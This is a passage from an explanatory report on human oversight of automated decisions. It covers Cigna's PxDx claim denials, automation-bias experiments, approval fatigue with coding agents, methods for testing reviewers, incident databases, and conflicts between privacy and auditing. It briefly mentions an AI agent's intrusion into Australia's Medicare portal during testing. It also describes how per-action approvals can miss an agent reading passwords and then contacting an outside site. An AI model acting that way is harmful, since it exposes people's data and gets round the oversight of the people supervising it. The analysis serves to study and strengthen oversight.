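There can be too many claims for doctors to properly review each one. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of 78 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would require hiring many more medical directors.

Even with more time, the doctors would have needed the patients' files to correct the software's important mistakes. The software compares codes well, so these mistakes are cases like van Terheyden's, in which the patient needed the test but the evidence was in the patient's file, not in the code. A doctor who sees only the codes can repeat the software's comparison but has no independent information to correct it with.

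Reviewers also check less carefully when errors are rare. If a system is right 19 times in 20, a careful reviewer finds nothing wrong 19 times in 20 and gradually comes to see checking as wasted effort. Disagreeing also usually takes more work than agreeing. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The company says they had no incentive to refuse claims. That may be true of their pay, but signing was still the quickest way through the queue.

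Even without a scorecard, effort affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Automation bias can persist even when reviewers have time and information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates it into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Cigna's doctors were exposed mainly to errors of commission, because PxDx sent them only the claims it had marked for refusal.

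### Experiments with medical experts

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions presented as coming from an AI. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but the share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists.

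A newer experiment found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert's revised estimate crossed a 25% threshold to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 abandoned a right answer, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure made the errors larger but not more frequent.

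Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments, a total that includes those where the AI was right. The rate among assessments where the AI was wrong must be higher, so the 7% isn't comparable with the mammogram figures.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker among experts working in their own field. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check. The mammogram results are hard to explain that way, but the point about incentives fits Cigna, which employed expert doctors and measured their speed.

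Doctors who read a colleague's opinion first may defer to it much as they would to a machine's output. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy with or without that label.

### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Two of the experiments show how the result depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

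| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Pairs tended to gain where people were better than the AI and lose where the AI was better, probably because people who were better than the AI could also tell when it was wrong. Pairs also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text or images, though far fewer experiments covered creative work. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and stronger models will have increased the number of tasks where a reviewer's corrections make the result worse.

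A patient's file should give a doctor a better basis for judging whether a test was necessary than a list of code pairs does. The doctors' review could therefore have been a useful check on PxDx if they had opened the files.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that such policies can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch errors that the evidence suggests people mostly can't catch. Promising human review then makes a flawed system seem acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to the reviewer. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public approval before using the algorithm.

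Cigna is a private company, but its case supports Green's argument. A former official who helped conceive PxDx said it seemed to fall into a "legal gray zone" until the company's lawyers approved it. Cigna would have found it much harder to defend automatic refusals on medical grounds without doctors' signatures. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law.

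The same case is also the best argument for keeping the rules requiring human review. The patients' claim for benefits failed, but their claim based on the promise that a medical director would decide survived. Without that promise, they would have had much less to sue over. A reviewer can also learn facts that were never in the data, and a patient needs someone with the authority to accept them. Green is right that requiring a human reviewer is worth little without evidence that the reviewer catches errors, which is a reason to add a test of this to the rule. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not require such a test. On automation bias, it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

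### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask users for permission before they run a command or change a file. This can lead to approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests.

A 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If 95% of the proposed actions were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 95%. To judge how well users review actions, we need to know whether the harmful ones are among the 7% they refuse, which the approval rate doesn't show.

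A user who approves requests one at a time can also miss the danger of combining private data with a way to send it out. They see only two ordinary requests, one to read a file of passwords and another, several minutes later, to contact an outside website.

Many users stop approving individual actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting can work well when a mistake is easy to undo. It comes too late once a database has been deleted or a payment sent, so the software should still ask before taking those actions.

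### How to test a reviewer

The direct way to test a reviewer is to add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. If a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the 500 errors corrects 200 and misses 300. Review then reduces the error rate from 5% to 3%, which is useful but a much smaller improvement than most people would expect when a person checks every decision.

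A reviewer can also add errors by overturning correct decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, treats rejecting correct advice as a separate failure called algorithm aversion. If the reviewer overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct cases, that adds 190 errors and brings the total to 490, almost as many as with no review.

A catch rate from a small test is uncertain. With *c* for the measured rate and *n* for the number of seeded errors, the 95% margin is roughly

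1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*).

If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 seeded errors, their estimated catch rate is 40%, plus or minus 14 points, so between 230 and 370 of the 500 real errors might get through. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 seeded errors. A very poor reviewer can be identified with fewer, since someone who catches none of 50 probably has a true catch rate below 6%.

The seeded errors have to resemble real ones closely enough that the reviewer can't tell them apart. At Cigna, they would be claims with a mismatched code and a file that shows the test was needed. The company must remove them before anyone receives a letter. Seeding can also make a reviewer more alert than usual, especially when real errors are rare. Adding 50 errors to 10,000 cases doubles the number of errors if 50 cases are already wrong, but raises it by only 10% if 500 are.

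Checking routine records is an easier way to spot poor review. If an independent check of a random sample gives an estimate of 500 errors and the reviewer has overturned only 10 decisions, the reviewer has caught at most 2% of the errors. Time per case is useful mainly for showing that no real review took place. Nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who takes five minutes may still be deferring to the machine.

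### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output | Automation bias | More work on every case |
| Review of selected cases | Volume and rare errors | Errors outside the selection |
| A second reader | One person's lapses | Both may miss the same errors |
| A cap on workload | Volume | Cost, and no gain without better information |
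| Power to stop the system | The same error in many cases | Somebody has to notice the pattern |

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduced over-reliance. This doesn't always prevent it, since the experts in the tumour experiment had also made their own estimates first. Explanations of the machine's answer are less dependable. They reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. A note pointing to the relevant line in a patient's file would be easy to check.

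In the 167 hours it takes to spend one minute on each of 10,000 cases, a reviewer could spend five minutes on each of 2,000 selected cases. Suppose those 2,000 include 300 of the 500 errors and the extra time raises the catch rate to 80%. The reviewer then catches 240 errors instead of 200. The selection should not rely only on the system's own confidence, because confident mistakes would go unreviewed. Reviewing a random sample of the other 8,000 would show roughly how many errors the selection misses.

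*Second readers.* If a second reader independently caught 40% of the 300 remaining errors, 180 would get through. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice because the second reader will often find the same cases difficult. It will be smaller still if the second reader can see the first reader's decision, because people tend to follow wrong advice from any source.

*Workload caps.* At five minutes per claim, a doctor can review 96 claims in an eight-hour day. With a cap at that level, Cigna would have had to hire more doctors, pay more claims or shorten the list. But doctors who still saw only the codes would have made the same decisions more slowly.

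*Power to stop.* If the list wrongly leaves out a diagnosis, every patient with that diagnosis gets the same wrong refusal, and correcting a few refusals doesn't fix the list. A medical director who notices this should be able to take the procedure off the list the same day, so that Cigna pays those claims until someone has checked the policy. By Cigna's estimate, doing this for the nerve test would have cost about $200,000 a month.

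## How well the seven pillars fit recorded incidents, and where their controls conflict

Public records of AI incidents are a better test of the seven pillars than cases chosen to illustrate them. The people who compile the records don't use the pillars to decide what to include, so the records can include failures that the pillars leave out.

### What the records hold

The AI Incident Database, run by a US nonprofit, collects reports, mostly from the news, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. It combines reports of the same event into one numbered incident, and by mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1,828. Editors can label incidents under several classification schemes. One scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers the kind of harm, such as injury or financial loss. Another, called "Goals, Methods, and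 Failures", covers the system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure. But according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

A tracker at MIT uses a language model to fill this gap. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker has classified 1,600 of the database's incidents. The tracker records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. It also sorts incidents into seven areas of risk with 24 subdivisions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of the incidents were intentional and only 2% arose before deployment. The largest area is malicious actors, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

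### Harms that fit no pillar

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 into themes. The table adds the pillar that best fits most incidents in each theme.

| Theme | Incidents | Closest pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | None |
| Political influence | 25 | None |
| Synthetic sexual images and abuse | 12 | None |
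| Errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 | Reliability, human oversight |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 | Reliability |
| Other misuse of synthetic images and voices | 12 | Privacy, in part |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusions or violence | 11 | Reliability, in part |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Security, in part |
| Policing, military and other institutional decisions | 8 | Fairness, reliability, accountability |
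| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Fairness, transparency, in part |

Scams, political influence and sexual images make up 64 of the 148 incidents, or 43%, and nearly all of these are deliberate misuse. In one $13,000 extortion scam, a caller apparently used an AI copy of the voice of a Washington man's daughter. The voice generator may have worked as its provider intended.

Security is the pillar closest to misuse, but its controls protect a system from attackers, and misuse requires controls that protect the public from the system's own users. For example, a provider of voice software might check that people have agreed to have their voices copied, refuse certain requests and mark the audio as synthetic. Accountability is also harder to establish in misuse cases. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the AI developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents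 since 2023.

Providers of image, voice and video tools should add misuse to the seven pillars, with its own failure modes, controls and owner. The original list is closer to complete for a hospital or welfare office that uses a risk score, because its staff have fewer ways to use the score to harm the public.

Environmental harm also fits no pillar, but incident records contain little about it. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* never showed more than three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in a year. Such counts are a poor measure of environmental harm because there is seldom a single event for a journalist to report. Measurements of energy and water use would better show whether the list needs an environmental pillar.

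### What happens after an incident

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article per entry. They used a language model to extract how organisations, courts and others responded, and classified the responses in 6,893 entries.

The most common response was investigating the incident, found in 2,250 entries (33%), followed by reporting it, found in 2,163 (31%). The third most common was containing the harm and restoring service in two of the databases, and action by regulators in the other. Depending on the database, 20% to 25% of entries mentioned a restriction on the system or its use, and 3% to 4% mentioned denial or avoidance.

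Popchanovska and colleagues warn that they recorded reported responses, which may not have worked or even taken place, so a promise counts as much as a completed repair. For example, the technology site CNET told staff that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by the next month it was reportedly preparing to start again. Lawsuits also make the news more often than engineers' repairs, and a company that says nothing may never appear in an article. An organisation therefore can't use the ranking to decide which response to choose.

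### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful failures per use × share of failures recorded.

If people use chatbots twice as much and the share of failures recorded rises by half, the number of recorded incidents triples, even if the chatbots are no more dangerous per use. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors rose eightfold from 2022 to 2025. Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the overall rise in incidents partly reflects closer media attention.

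Editors' choices also affect incident counts. After reading about manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched older local news for similar cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which searches the news automatically, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and the list includes interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither the count nor the share is a failure rate, because neither accounts for how often AI is used.

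There is also no settled definition of a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs, or that harms many people, should count once or many times. Robodebt, which claimed false debts from about 433,000 people, could count as one incident, and so could one phone call with a cloned voice. Weighting incidents by severity would help if people agreed on severity, but in a ten-incident pilot, two expert reviewers reached only "fair" agreement (0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

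Incident records are still useful for finding failure modes a developer hadn't thought of. An organisation has to count uses as well as failures to learn how often its own system fails.

### Bias testing and privacy

A control for one pillar can also weaken another. Bias tests, for instance, need sensitive data that privacy law restricts.

Amsterdam eased this conflict by running the journalists' tests itself and giving them only totals, so no personal records left the city. Lighthouse Reports received counts of right and wrong flags for applicants grouped in eight ways. The counts covered three datasets and the model before and after reweighting, which allows up to 48 comparisons. These totals were enough to show that the first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants.

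A signed copy of each dataset would have made the city's results easier to reproduce, and the journalists would not have had to rely on the city's word if an independent auditor had run the tests.

Published totals can also reveal information about individuals. Amsterdam's age groupings included people under 40 and people under 50, so subtracting one total from the other gives the results for people in their forties. If a small sample had only one such person, the subtraction would reveal whether the model had flagged them. A city can withhold any figure that would isolate fewer than, say, ten people, but then it can't publish results for the smallest groups.

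That part of the conflict is unavoidable, but it rarely justifies not testing for bias at all. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Both could have run a basic test without giving records to outsiders.

### Differential privacy and small groups

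Differentially private training caps each example's influence on the model and adds noise, which can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. Suppose a batch has 950 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 50 of darker-skinned people. If each photograph can move the model by at most 1 unit and the noise is typically about 20 units, the noise is about 2% of the larger group's maximum influence but 40% of the smaller group's. The cap can also hurt the smaller group more when the model gets that group's photographs wrong more often, because those photographs would otherwise have the most influence.

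In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov trained a model to classify gender from photographs. The model was less accurate for darker-skinned faces, and training it with differential privacy widened the gap.

Later results are more encouraging. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada and colleagues took models already trained on other images and applied differential privacy only during fine-tuning. The resulting models came within a few percent of the accuracy of the best non-private models. Performance gaps between demographic groups were no larger in their private medical classifiers than in non-private ones.

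The definition itself shows when the conflict is unavoidable. The limit of e^ε for one record becomes, for a group of *k* records,

e^(*k*ε),

ignoring the small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 and a group of five people, this is e^0.5, or about 1.65. The model must therefore come out much the same whether or not those five are in the data, so it can't reliably learn anything that only their records show. With ε = 2 and a group of 50, the limit is e^100, which is no practical restriction. Any loss of accuracy for that group comes from the training method, and a better method could reduce it.

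Collecting more examples from the smaller group is the most direct remedy. Reweighting, which Amsterdam used, is less suitable here. If one record counts 1.2 times as much as before, developers need about 20% more noise to give the same privacy guarantee.

### Explanations, training records and gaming

An attacker can also learn from the explanations a company gives its customers. The most obvious leak is an explanation that includes other people's results, like the list of scores the court's expert wanted in the Vienna phone case. Feature attributions can leak information more subtly. A model's predictions are often more confident for records it trained on, so small changes to those records affect the score less. Some explanations are based on the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each input. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel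 and Zick found that attackers could use the difference in sensitivity shown by these explanations to infer whether a record had been in the training data.

A company can avoid most of this by using invented examples instead of real customers, testing its explanations for leaks, and limiting how many explanations one person can request, since a refused applicant needs only one and an attacker usually needs many.

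Explanations may also help people game a score. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover studied a Colombian poverty score that qualified families for welfare programmes if they fell below a cutoff. Around the time local officials received the formula, the number of families just below the cutoff jumped, which suggests that somebody was adjusting the answers used to calculate the score.

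Applicants can respond to an explanation without cheating. If the phone company tells them that missed payments count against them and they start paying on time, they have become better customers. Closing a spare credit card might also raise the score, but without making anyone more likely to pay. If a score is easy to game in this way, its design is mainly at fault, and the company should rely on facts that it can verify and that applicants can't easily change without also changing their risk of not paying.

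Fraud detection is harder because telling a suspect exactly which pattern raised the alarm also tells a fraudster what to avoid. No wording completely solves this, but the agency can tell the suspect which facts are in dispute and give the full method to a court, as the EU's Court of Justice requires when a company claims a trade secret.

### Logs and personal data

To find out why a system failed, investigators may need to see what users wrote, what the system did and which version was running. But storing this creates a collection of personal data that somebody could steal. Sidhu and colleagues point out that replacing names with codes doesn't fully protect people, since attackers can sometimes still identify them.

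South Korea's justice ministry had a related problem with the masking of sensitive text in its published records of parole hearings. The OECD's monitor reports that people could get past the masking with AI tools or by copying and pasting, which exposed sensitive data about 507 people for more than a year. These were public records rather than internal logs, but they show how documents that let outsiders check decisions can also expose the people concerned. The design was poor because the ministry could have deleted the sensitive text before publication instead of masking it.

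Deciding how long to keep logs is harder. A chatbot company that records 10,000 conversations a day would hold 7.3 million after two years. If it deleted them after 30 days, it would hold 300,000, and a thief would get 96% fewer. But a 30-day limit can destroy evidence. OpenAI's security team recorded the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal up to 54 days after it happened.

The company can ease the conflict by storing records of the system's actions separately from people's conversations. It could keep a log of commands, times, model versions and the addresses of contacted servers for several years, and delete conversations after a few weeks unless someone reports a problem. The action log still needs protection, because a command can contain a name or a password. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had set the task itself during training and testing, so it could have kept a full record of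 the agent's commands without storing any customer's conversation.

Some conflict remains between logging and privacy when a system makes decisions about people, because nobody can check a refused insurance claim, for example, without the facts behind it. The insurer already has those facts in the patient's file, so the log can point to the exact version of the file that the system used. This avoids creating a second copy that could be stolen, but the insurer must keep that version for as long as the patient can appeal.
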